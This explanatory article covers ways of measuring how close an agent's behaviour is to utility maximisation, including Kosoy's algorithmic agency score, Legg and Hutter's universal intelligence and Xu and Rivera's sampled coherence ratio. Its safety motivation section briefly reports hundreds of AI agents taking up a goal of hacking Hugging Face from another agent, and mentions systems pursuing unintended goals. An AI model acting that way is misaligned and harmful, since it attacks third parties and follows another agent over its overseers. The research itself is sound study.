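# Measuring how close an agent's behaviour is to maximising a utility function: how incomputable definitions are approximated

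## What does it mean for behaviour to be close to utility maximisation?

Utility maximisation is the standard account of rational choice in economics, game theory and much of artificial intelligence. On this account, an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it picks the action with the highest utility on average. People, animals and machines fit this description only roughly, so researchers have tried to measure how well a given behaviour fits it. Different researchers call this measure goal-directedness, coherence or agency. Goal-directedness, the broadest of these terms, is the degree to which behaviour is well described as pursuing some goal.

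The most thorough definitions compare behaviour with every goal it might serve, or depend on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses a goal. Nobody can do these calculations in general, so existing measurements are approximations.

### States, actions and rewards

A robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with two rooms, a hall and a kitchen, can stay where it is or move to the other room at every step. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this setup with a list of states (which room the cleaner is in), a list of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Here these probabilities are all 0 or 1, because the cleaner's actions always succeed. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Without randomness, the cleaner has four possible policies: go to the kitchen and stay there,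 go to the hall and stay there, stay in whichever room it starts in, or move at every step.

A reward function adds a goal to the model by scoring single states or transitions. Suppose each step in the kitchen gives a reward of 1 and each step in the hall gives 0. The utility of a whole run is usually the discounted sum of its rewards, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. With γ = 0.9, a cleaner that starts in the kitchen and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One that starts in the hall and goes straight to the kitchen collects 9. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any starting state. The table gives each policy's average discounted total when half the runs start in each room, both for this reward and for the opposite one, which gives 1 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen.

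| Policy | Kitchen reward | Hall reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and stay | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the hall and stay | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Stay put | 5 | 5 |
| Always move | 5 | 5 |

If the goal is known to be time in the kitchen, the first column of numbers is only a start towards measuring closeness. A cleaner that always moves earns 5 out of a possible 9.5, but so does one that tosses a coin at every step, so earning about half the maximum doesn't mean a cleaner is halfway to being a maximiser. The units are also arbitrary. Doubling every reward, or adding the same bonus to every step, changes all the totals but not the optimal policy.

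Often nobody knows the agent's goal. An observer who tests only for time in the kitchen will misjudge the cleaner that goes to the hall and stays there, because it spends as little time as possible in the kitchen but as much as possible in the hall. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a policy against the utility function if that function is known, and otherwise takes the policy's best score over a whole class of candidate functions. Its example of an unknown utility function is that of a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence its users' preferences, without a clear idea in which direction.

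Reinforcement learning adjusts an AI system according to a numerical reward. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, warns against treating this reward as the trained system's known goal, because agents trained this way often do not adopt it as their own, especially when they later run in a different environment.

### Why some utility function always fits

Once the goal is open, there is a cheap way to make any policy look optimal. Pay the cleaner 1 for every move and 0 for every stay, and always moving becomes the best it can do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the general argument. Take any policy at all, and define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step and every departure from it earns less. (Where a run can end early, a departure might buy extra steps, so the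 reward must then stay at 0 for good after the first one.)

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so asking whether an agent does this doesn't distinguish one agent from another. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that assigns the highest value to exactly those twitches.

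*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict without seeing a chess computer's code that it will not take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

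For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively with this strategy really has beliefs and desires. A goal matters only if it helps us predict behaviour, and the twitching creature's goal does not, because we would have to know every twitch already to write it down.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett accepted that a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further. It treats the stance as optional, allows that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and expresses doubt that checking whether behaviour is optimal for some task can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents. On this view, a goal-directedness score measures how well one way of modelling a system works, and a different modeller could fairly report a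 different score.

### Three repairs

MacDermott and colleagues point out that, to turn the stance into a number, every proposed measure needs a way to rule out the trivial goal or at least penalise it. Three ways of doing this are in use, and most measures combine them.

One is to prefer simple goals. The description complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference machine. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. A simplicity prior gives shorter descriptions more weight. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) considers giving a description of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A goal that spells out a complicated policy action by action is about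 as long as the policy and gets almost no weight. Other goals are much shorter than a mechanical description of the agent. A mechanical description of the neural network that picks moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

The exact definitions by Vanessa Kosoy and by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter depend on the length of an object's shortest program, which no algorithm can compute for every object. Practical work uses cruder measures of simplicity instead. For example, the post *measuring coherence of policies in toy environments 2* counts a reward function as simple if it rewards only a few transitions.

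Another repair is to allow goals about states of the world but not about the agent's own actions. This is enough to make the question non-trivial in the flat. "Always move" is optimal only for room rewards that value both rooms equally, and these make every policy optimal. MacDermott and colleagues note that without the restriction, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they see little point in testing a language model against the text it outputs.

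But the restriction also excludes some ordinary goals. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. She has wasted nothing if she wanted a trip, but a goal that depends only on where she is at each moment cannot represent wanting a trip. Adding a record of where she has been to the state solves this, but if the record also covers her actions, the trivial goal is allowed again. How much the restriction achieves therefore depends on how someone chooses to define the states.

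The remaining repair is to add a baseline. MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a hypothesised goal predicts the agent's actions and subtract the accuracy of uniformly random guessing. Orseau and colleagues use a stronger baseline, called a device, which describes the system directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs. They give agents and devices equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that an observed trajectory came from an agent. A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain its parabolic path, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short.

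The result can depend on the choice of baseline. The cleaner that always moves behaves nothing like one that picks its actions at random, but the words "always move" describe its behaviour completely, so no goal could describe it better.

Averaging over all reward functions combines the baseline with the restriction on goals, and the flat is small enough to work out the result by hand. Suppose we draw a reward for each room at random, say between −1 and 1, and find the optimal policy. In half the draws the kitchen has the higher reward, so the optimal policy is to go there and stay. In the other half, it is to go to the hall and stay. Staying put and always moving are optimal only when the two rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero. If we instead choose an action at random for each room, each of the four policies has a one in four chance. A random goal is therefore twice as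 likely as random actions to produce the policy of going to the kitchen and staying there, but it has zero probability of producing "always move".

*measuring coherence of policies in toy environments 2* defines coherence as a ratio of this kind, although its basic version assigns rewards to transitions instead of states. Even the ten states and four actions in its experiments allow about a million policies, and the average is taken over every possible combination of rewards.

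### Why anyone wants the number

Most of the demand for such measurements comes from AI safety. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, reason that a system can pursue an unintended goal only if its behaviour is coherent and goal-directed, so this is worth checking first. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success on a task becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems grow more capable, since helpful behaviour may also serve bad aims. Levine cites a real incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent gave it to them.

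The number also bears on a long-running dispute over whether capable AI systems will tend to be coherent maximisers. The argument that they will starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries (gambles over outcomes). Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, does not abruptly reverse a preference when probabilities shift slightly, and keeps its preference between two lotteries when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Then it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks these conditions can lose money. Levine explains that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, only poorer. Competition may eliminate such agents, and reinforcement learning trains agents on a numerical objective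 from the start.

Shah objects that the twitching creature also maximises "some utility function". To conclude that an AI system will steer the world towards outcomes, we need a further premise about what the system cares about, and the theorem does not provide one. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

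Grace argues that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out, and that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it. She imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for the morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for agreeing to come only in the evenings. Some odd utility function fits that sequence. But if the assistant actually values gym access and money, it is wasting money, and the assistant, its makers and its competitors all have reason to act on that. Grace expects such corrections to produce more goal-directed behaviour on the whole. She does not know how strong this pressure towards coherence is, and acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of years of it have not made humans coherent.

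Her argument establishes a direction at most, and it does not refute Shah's logical point. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, whom Grace lists as agreeing with Shah, later mentored the work behind *measuring coherence of policies in toy environments 2*. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments 2* tries to define coherence so that some policies have more of it than others. Such a definition would let people test whether more capable systems are more coherent.

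It would still look only at behaviour, and an example from Grace shows why that is a concern. Two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy where it is. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second is likely to drive off once the quarrel is over.

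## Which exact definitions exist, and why can they not be computed?

No program can compute either goal-directed intelligence or universal intelligence. Vanessa Kosoy, who is working on a general mathematical theory of agents, defined goal-directed intelligence because she wanted to know whether an observer given only a policy can tell if it pursues a goal, and which one. Her score is in bits and measures how well a goal explains what the agent does. Universal intelligence, an older score from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, uses much of the same mathematics but measures how well an agent succeeds.

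### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's agent takes actions and receives observations, and its policy may depend on the whole history so far. The utility function scores whole histories. The agent also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the ways its environment might respond, because whether a policy is sensible depends on what the agent expects.

A suitable prior can also make any policy optimal, even for an ordinary goal. If the agent believes that every action other than the one it takes leads to disaster, then whatever it does is optimal for avoiding disaster. Kosoy therefore penalises the complexity of both the goal and the prior, and requires the policy to be much more complex than the two together.

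This definition nearly fails because "the best policy for this goal and this prior" is a description of the policy, and it is barely longer than the goal and the prior. If that phrase always amounted to a program, no optimal policy could be much more complex than its own goal. Kosoy at first concluded that the definition had to count computing time as well as length, but then noticed that using the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, avoids the problem. This prior mixes all the environments that a program can simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, but no program can compute the mixture. The best policy under this prior has a short description in words, but in general no program can compute it.

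In her first version, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a prior and a utility function U such that every policy with at least as much expected utility as π has a description complexity of at least K(U) + g + D. Here D is the prior's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the universal prior, which measures in bits how much the two distributions differ. D is infinite if the prior completely rules out something that the universal prior allows, so a dogmatic belief in disaster makes D very large and the condition much harder to meet.

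Kosoy's version of 2023, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, puts this into one formula:

g(π) = sup over (U, M) of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum runs over all policies π′ that are at least as good as π.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The policy to be scored |
| U | A candidate utility function, with values from 0 to 1, that some program can compute |
| M | A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program; each such machine has its own universal prior, so choosing M means choosing a prior |
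| π′ | A rival policy whose expected utility, for the goal U and the prior of M, is at least that of π |
| K(π′) | The rival's description complexity, in bits |
| K(U, M) | The description complexity of U and M together, in bits |
| sup | The highest value that any pair (U, M) reaches or approaches |

To calculate the score, one would take each possible pair of goal and prior, find the length of the shortest program that serves the goal at least as well as π does, and subtract the number of bits needed to state the goal and the prior. The score is the highest result over all pairs.

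The trivial goal, which rewards π for acting like π, now scores about zero. Only policies that act like π do as well on this goal, so the first term is K(π). Specifying the goal requires specifying π, so the second term is also about K(π), and the two terms nearly cancel. A reader of the first version worried that wrapping a policy in a reward function adds almost no length, so every policy could easily be given a goal. Kosoy replied that a high score requires a goal much shorter than the policy, which a wrapper can never be.

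### What the score gives to particular policies

The score g(π) is never greater than K(π), the complexity of the policy. Since π is at least as good as itself, it is always one of the policies in the minimum, so the minimum is at most K(π). Subtracting K(U, M) cannot raise this value, because K(U, M) is a length and cannot be negative. Every pair (U, M) therefore gives at most K(π). Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

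An agent that tosses a coin before every action therefore scores about zero, because its program is only a line or two long. But if a policy follows a long fixed table that was filled in beforehand by tossing coins, its shortest program is about as long as the table, so the bound allows a high score. The score is probably still low, because for most simple goals some short program does as well as the table, and a goal made to fit the table is as long as the table. Kosoy conjectured in 2023 that randomly generated policies score low on average, but had not proved it.

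AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is at the other extreme. It always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the universal prior. If U is AIXI's own goal and M is its own machine, only optimal policies do as well as AIXI. If none of those policies has a program, the minimum is infinite, and subtracting the finite number K(U, M) leaves AIXI with an infinite score. Every policy that a real computer can run has a program, so its score is finite.

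The robot cleaner from the previous section scores low for a different reason. All four of its policies have programs of only a few lines, so none can score more than a few lines' worth of bits. Changing the reference machine can shift description complexities, and therefore the score, by a fixed number of bits, and for policies this simple the shift may be larger than the score. Kosoy's measure therefore can't distinguish the cleaner that goes to the kitchen from the one that always moves, although comparing random goals with random actions separates them easily. The measure is informative only for policies complex enough that the shift doesn't matter.

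A high score also doesn't identify a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is AIXI for two different utility functions, the functions must agree locally up to a change of scale. Readers pointed out that a policy can stay optimal when the utility function is changed in situations the policy never enters, for instance by setting utility to zero after an action the agent doesn't take. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested that a modified version might hold.

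### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up an agent's performance over all of them:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a program can compute and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy π in the environment μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a simplicity prior over environments, so simpler ones get more weight.

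IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. A learner that also remembers its previous action scores higher still, and AIXI gets the maximum.

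In this formula the environment supplies the rewards, so there is no goal to infer. Legg and Hutter chose this because rewards can guide an arbitrary machine or an animal even when nobody can explain the task to it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives another reason: if agents brought their own utility functions, the measure would favour some agents merely because their functions produce large numbers. Kosoy's score lets each agent have its own utility function but avoids this problem, because it never adds utilities up and uses them only to decide which policies are at least as good as π.

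A program that plays chess skilfully in order to lose, whatever the rewards, has low universal intelligence because it gets no reward in any environment that rewards winning. Kosoy's definition treats losing at chess as just as valid a goal as winning, and the descriptions of the two goals are almost exactly the same length.

Universal intelligence also depends far more on the choice of reference machine than Kosoy's score does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI behave absurdly. For example, a machine can give most of its prior weight to a world in which any departure from one fixed action leads to an inescapable hell. AIXI then repeats that action forever, yet still gets the highest universal intelligence as measured with that machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.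 Kosoy's formula avoids this problem because the search over M already covers every machine's prior. Changing the reference machine only changes the description lengths by a bounded amount. The formula gives the agent in this example a low score because "always take this action" is a short program.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that universal intelligence is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. Legg and Hutter intended that bias as a form of Occam's razor. They also accept that universal intelligence is a definition, not a practical test, and that a test could only try an agent in a finite sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) later tested agents this way.

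### Why nobody can compute description complexity

Both formulas contain K. An upper bound on K is easy to get, because an object's complexity is no greater than the length of any program that produces it. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a procedure for improving this bound. It runs every program up to a certain length for t steps, finds the shortest one that has produced the object and stopped, takes its length as the estimate, and repeats with a larger t. The estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches K.

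But nobody can tell when the estimate has reached the true value, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can decide whether a running program will ever stop. Vitányi adds that for any running time and any margin of error, the estimate is still wrong by more than that margin for infinitely many objects.

Lower bounds on K are much harder to compute than upper bounds. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) gives a short proof that no algorithm can produce correct lower bounds on K that grow without limit. If one could, we could write a program that takes a number n and searches for an object whose complexity the algorithm has certified to be at least n. The first object it finds can be described by this program together with n. Writing down n takes only about log n bits, so for large n the object's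 complexity is far below n, which contradicts the certificate. Every correct algorithm for lower bounds therefore has some fixed number that its bounds never exceed, however complex the object.

Nearly all strings have a complexity above this ceiling. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) restates the counting argument for this. There are too few short programs for every string to have one, so at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−c) of all n-bit strings have complexity n − c or more. With c = 10, more than 99.9% of million-bit strings have a complexity of at least 999,990 bits. A randomly drawn string of that length is therefore almost certainly complex, but no algorithm can prove that it is.

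In practice, people often estimate K as the length of a file after compression. Vitányi defends this for natural data, assuming that such data contain no hidden mathematical structure like that of the digits of π. A compressor finds no pattern in those digits, although a short program prints them. The estimate is risky for the moves of a planning algorithm for the same reason, since a compressor may find no pattern in a table of moves even when a short program, the planner itself, produces them all.

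### Why Kosoy's score is harder still

K can be approximated steadily from one side, but an estimate of Kosoy's score can move in either direction because the score is a difference of two complexities. Finding a shorter description of the goal raises the estimate, while finding a shorter rival policy lowers it.

The bound g(π) ≤ K(π) gives a valid upper limit on the score. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights cannot score more than about 16 million bits plus the length of the code that runs it. This limit is the same whether the network is an excellent planner or has random, untrained weights, so we learn very little from it.

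No algorithm can give a useful lower bound on g(π), which follows from the same bound together with Bauwens and Blinnikov's proof. Since K(π) is at least g(π), any proof that a policy scores 1,000 bits would also prove that its complexity is at least 1,000 bits. An algorithm that could prove ever higher scores would therefore give ever higher lower bounds on K, which no algorithm can do. Someone may find a short goal that fits a policy well, but beyond some fixed number of bits no general method can establish that the policy deserves its score, because there might be a much shorter explanation of the policy that nobody has thought of.

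Bauwens and Blinnikov's main result concerns a ratio of complexities rather than a difference, but it shows how hard it can be to approximate a quantity that rises with one complexity and falls with another. The ratio measures how different two strings are on a scale from 0 to 1, and machine learning researchers estimate it with compressors such as gzip. A constant guess of 1/2 is always within 1/2 of the truth. No method that only raises its estimate, or only lowers it, can do better than that for all strings. The estimates must sometimes rise and sometimes fall, and the total movement needed grows with the length of the strings.

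The supremum adds a search over all utility functions and all machines, which the bound makes finite in principle. If describing U and M takes more bits than describing π, the difference is negative, while a utility function that is indifferent to everything already gives a score close to zero. So only pairs with descriptions no longer than that of π matter. But for a 100-bit policy there may be around 2.5 × 10^30 such pairs, and each additional bit doubles the number.

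For each pair, one must then decide which policies are at least as good as π, which requires expected utilities under a universal prior, an infinite mixture that no program can compute. Even comparing two known utilities can be impossible, because calculating two real numbers to any desired accuracy may never show whether they are exactly equal. Kosoy doesn't regard this as a flaw. Requiring exact comparisons would restrict utility functions to a finite number of time steps, excluding even ordinary discounting. The optimal policy would then have a finite description, so the score would have an upper bound.

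Kosoy's 2023 score works as a definition only because its expected utilities cannot be computed. One reader argued that policies with a limited number of internal states always score low, because a short program could try out all such policies and imitate the best. Kosoy answered that the program could not find the best one, since measuring performance involves the universal prior. If a program could find it, "the best policy for this goal and this prior" would itself be a short program, and no policy would score high.

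### Short programs that plan well

The same weakness affects policies that are very good but not optimal. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) observes that chess becomes trivial with unlimited computing power, since a program can search the whole game tree. That program is short, and every chess player is compared with it when the prior takes the world to be a chess game. Skill at winning chess can therefore never score more than about the length of the search program.

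A reader of the 2023 definition turned this into a general objection. A program that approximates AIXI for some goal, with a number n that sets how thorough the approximation is, has length of about C + K(goal) + K(n), where C is the fixed length of the planning method. A very large n can have a very short description. For example, the Ackermann function grows so fast that its value at 4 is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Setting n to the function's value at k adds only about log k bits to the program's length.

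The next step is to find the goal that gives this planner its highest score. If that goal is at least about as complex as the planner's real goal, subtracting its complexity from the planner's length leaves at most about 2C + log k. If it is much simpler, the same planning method aimed at the simpler goal should serve that goal at least as well, and the same subtraction for this rival planner leaves about C + log k. Either way, a nearly perfect planner gets a low score. The reader acknowledged that the claim about the rival planner is plausible but not proved, since planning for a goal might occasionally serve it worse than planning for a different one.

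Kosoy called the point important and said she already knew of it. She expects the version based on K to be only a toy model, and would use a measure that includes computing resources in a more realistic one. The 2023 formula does not count running time, but a variant of her first proposal did. That variant describes a policy as a program that builds a circuit, which then chooses the actions. The complexity of the policy is a weighted sum of the program's length, the logarithms of the time needed to build and to run the circuit, and terms for memory. Because of the logarithms, a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the complexity as writing n bits into the program.

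Counting running time answers the reader's objection as stated. The thorough planner's penalty for running time is now roughly log n, where before it was only log k, and a rival with a smaller penalty must match its performance some other way. But a logarithmic penalty grows slowly. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, a search through 2^400 lines of play adds about 400 bits, as much as fifty characters of program text. A chess engine's score still has a low upper limit unless running time is penalised much more heavily, and Kosoy leaves the sizes of the penalties open.

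Penalising running time also removes the obstacle of programs that never stop. If each doubling of running time adds one bit, a program with a total penalty of c bits can run for at most about 2^c steps, so one could in principle run every candidate to the end and find the one with the lowest penalty. The computation grows exponentially with c, and the search over goals and priors remains. Kosoy lists as an open problem how much computation it takes to evaluate the score, even given the policy's full program.

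## Can one sample reward functions and count?

Kosoy's score requires a search over every computable goal and every prior. Xu and Rivera avoid the search by drawing goals at random. They define their measure for finite MDPs, in which a computer can in principle find an optimal policy for any given reward function. The measure compares two ways of picking a policy by lot. Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks an action at random in every state. Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a reward for every transition, uniformly between −1 and 1 and independently of the others, and then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The coherence ratio of a policy π, which Xu and Rivera call its goal-directedness, is

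G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = P(π | URS) × N

where N is the number of deterministic policies. The second form holds because UPS gives each of them the same probability, 1/N.

URS always produces exactly one policy, since it picks at random if several are optimal. Its probabilities therefore add up to 1, and the N scores average 1 in every environment. A score of 2 means that random goals produce the policy twice as often as random actions do. No policy can score above N, which makes it hard to compare scores from environments of different sizes. A score of 4 is the highest possible in the two-room flat, which has four policies, but modest in an environment with a million.

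### Rewards on rooms and rewards on moves

If each room gets one random reward, G is 2 for each of the two policies that settle in one room and 0 for the other two, as already worked out for the flat. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls behaviour like always moving "dominated", because no reward function on states makes it strictly best.

However, Xu and Rivera's definition puts the rewards on transitions, and the flat has four: staying in the kitchen, staying in the hall, and moving in each direction. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. In each room the cleaner compares two independent rewards, each equally likely to be higher, so every policy has probability 1/4 and scores 1.

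As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average matters, and the cleaner can stay in the kitchen forever, stay in the hall forever, or keep going back and forth. Going back and forth earns the mean of two rewards, m, and is optimal if m exceeds both rewards for staying. We can rescale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which policy is optimal. The chance that both rewards for staying fall below m is then m². The average of m² is its variance plus its squared mean, 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24, so always moving scores 4 × 7/24 = 7/6. By symmetry, the two policies that settle in one room share the remaining 17/24 equally and score 17/12 each. Staying in whichever room the cleaner starts in would be optimal only if the two rewards for staying were equal, so that policy scores 0.

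| Policy | Rewards on rooms (any γ above 0) | Rewards on transitions, γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and stay | 2 | 1 | 1.36 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 |
| Go to the hall and stay | 2 | 1 | 1.36 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 |
| Always move | 0 | 1 | 1.17 | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 |
| Stay put | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |

The cleaner that always moves behaves the same way in every column, but its score rises from the lowest possible to above average. The score changes because the columns differ in whether a goal can be about moving or only about being somewhere. Xu and Rivera use both kinds of reward. Their largest reinforcement learning experiment puts rewards on states, so its scores do not measure quite the same thing as scores from the basic definition.

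The observer also chooses the discount factor, and at γ = 0 the ratio can't distinguish between policies. Xu and Rivera argue loosely that short-sighted policies tend to score low when γ is high. If one large immediate reward determines what to do in a state, the same reward function suits many policies that agree in that state and differ elsewhere, so the probability is divided among them.

### Sparse rewards and near-optimal policies

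URS treats all reward functions alike, so a policy gets as much credit for serving a set of unrelated rewards as for serving a goal that is easy to state. Xu and Rivera propose uniform sparsity sampling (USS) to correct this. USS picks a number k, chooses k transitions at random, draws rewards for them, gives every other transition a reward of zero or nearly zero, and then picks an optimal policy for the resulting reward function. In their small MDPs, k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to the number of transitions. For larger systems, they suggest fixing k at 1% of the number of transitions.

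USS amounts to a simplicity prior for a very crude language, in which a reward function is described by how many transitions carry a reward, which ones they are, and the size of each reward to 16 bits. In an MDP with 40 transitions, a function that rewards one of them takes about 27 bits, and a function that rewards all 40 takes about 645. If every number of rewarded transitions is equally likely, USS gives each function a weight of exactly 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. The language has no way to shorten a description, so there is no need to search for a shorter one, but it also can't express patterns. The rule "reward every step onto a black square" has to be written as a long list of entries, so USS gives it very little weight.

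Sparsity can also change the ranking of policies. If just one of the flat's four transitions carries a reward, positive or negative, then for any γ above 0, always moving scores 1.5, the two policies that settle in one room score 1 each, and staying put scores 0.5. Always moving scores highest because a reward for the single move from kitchen to hall is enough to keep the cleaner moving back and forth.

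Xu and Rivera also divide a policy's probability under USS by its probability under URS, to see how sparse the goals of an already coherent policy are. This ratio can mislead on its own. At γ = 0.9, staying put has a ratio of about 4.3, by far the highest of the four, only because its probability under URS is so small.

In all these versions, only exactly optimal behaviour counts, and real agents never achieve that in any non-trivial task. Exact optimality is also a fragile criterion, because if two routes lead to the same prize, an arbitrarily small bonus on one rules out the other. Xu and Rivera therefore add an optional step that draws a tolerance ε between 0 and 1 and then picks a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the optimum, for example by stopping an agent's training early.

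A tolerance moves all scores towards 1, because URS becomes UPS when the tolerance is wide enough to admit every policy. In the flat with rewards on rooms and γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.45 in the average discounted total raises the score of staying put from 0 to about 0.11. Early stopping also makes the score depend partly on the training method, because it favours whichever near-optimal policies that method reaches first.

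### How many draws it takes

The direct way to estimate P(π | URS) is to draw reward functions, solve the MDP for each, and count how often π is the solution. A few hundred draws are enough for the flat. But with 10 states and 4 actions there are 4^10 policies, just over a million, so a policy with an average score turns up about once in a million draws.

If a policy has probability p, its count in n draws has a relative error of about 1/√(pn), so the policy must appear about 100 times to bring the error down to 10%. For p = 10^−6 this takes 10^8 draws, each of which requires solving an MDP. At a thousand solutions per second, that is feasible in a little over a day, and the same draws can be used for every policy. With 20 states, the same precision for an average policy takes about 10^14 draws, or about 3,500 years.

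Taxi, a standard test game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination, has 500 states and 6 actions, so there are 6^500 possible policies, or about 10^389. A policy could be 10^300 times as likely under URS as under UPS and still be too rare to appear in any sample we could count.

Too few draws make the estimates coarse as well as noisy. With 10,000 draws and a million policies, a policy that turns up once gets an estimated score of about 105 and one that turns up twice gets about 210, so no estimate between 0 and 105 is possible. A policy that never turns up gets an estimate of 0, but its true score could be anything up to about 300, at 95% confidence.

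Xu and Rivera generated unstructured MDPs, where each action leads to a random mixture of next states, and computed the optimal policy for 10,000 random reward functions. The most common optimal policy appeared between one and three times. They concluded that the distribution was roughly uniform, and found that sparser rewards did not make it less uniform. The result was similar but slightly weaker for MDPs where each action leads to one randomly chosen state.

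This is weaker evidence of uniformity than it looks. With 10 states and 4 actions, the size of their main experiments, 10,000 draws from a uniform distribution would contain about 48 pairs of matching policies, so a top count of one would need a larger MDP. About one time in seven, the draws would also contain a triple. Suppose instead that only a quarter of the policies can ever be optimal and that each of these scores 4. The draws would then typically contain two or three triples and almost never a quadruple, so the top count would again be three. Counting matching pairs would distinguish the two cases, since the second would produce about 190 pairs instead of 48. The number of pairs gives the average score of the policies URS produces, but not the score of any single policy.

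Uniformity is still plausible in these MDPs. If every action leads to a broad mixture of states, the future is much the same whatever the agent does. The actions then differ mainly in their immediate reward, as in the flat at γ = 0, where every policy scores 1.

Sampling reward functions can estimate how often a single action is optimal, but these estimates do not determine the probability that a whole policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action as the chance that it is optimal in a given state when the reward function is random. With six actions, at least one must have a probability of 1/6 or more, so a few thousand draws would estimate the likely ones well even in Taxi. In the flat with rewards on rooms, staying is optimal with probability 1/2 in the kitchen and 1/2 in the hall. Multiplying these gives the policy of always staying put a probability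 of 1/4 and a score of 1. Its true score is 0, because staying in the kitchen and staying in the hall are never optimal for the same reward function, and multiplying the probabilities loses that information.

Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio indirectly instead, by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

### Averages that sampling handles well

Random reward functions work much better for quantities to which every draw contributes. Turner and colleagues formalise power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is the average amount that an optimal agent can earn from the next step onwards, rescaled to the size of a single reward:

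POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a random reward function on states, and V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward an agent can expect from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the starting state, because the agent has no control over it. If the two rooms of the flat have independent rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 in either room, the expected value of the higher of two draws. If someone locks the door, POWER falls to 1/2, the expected value of one draw.

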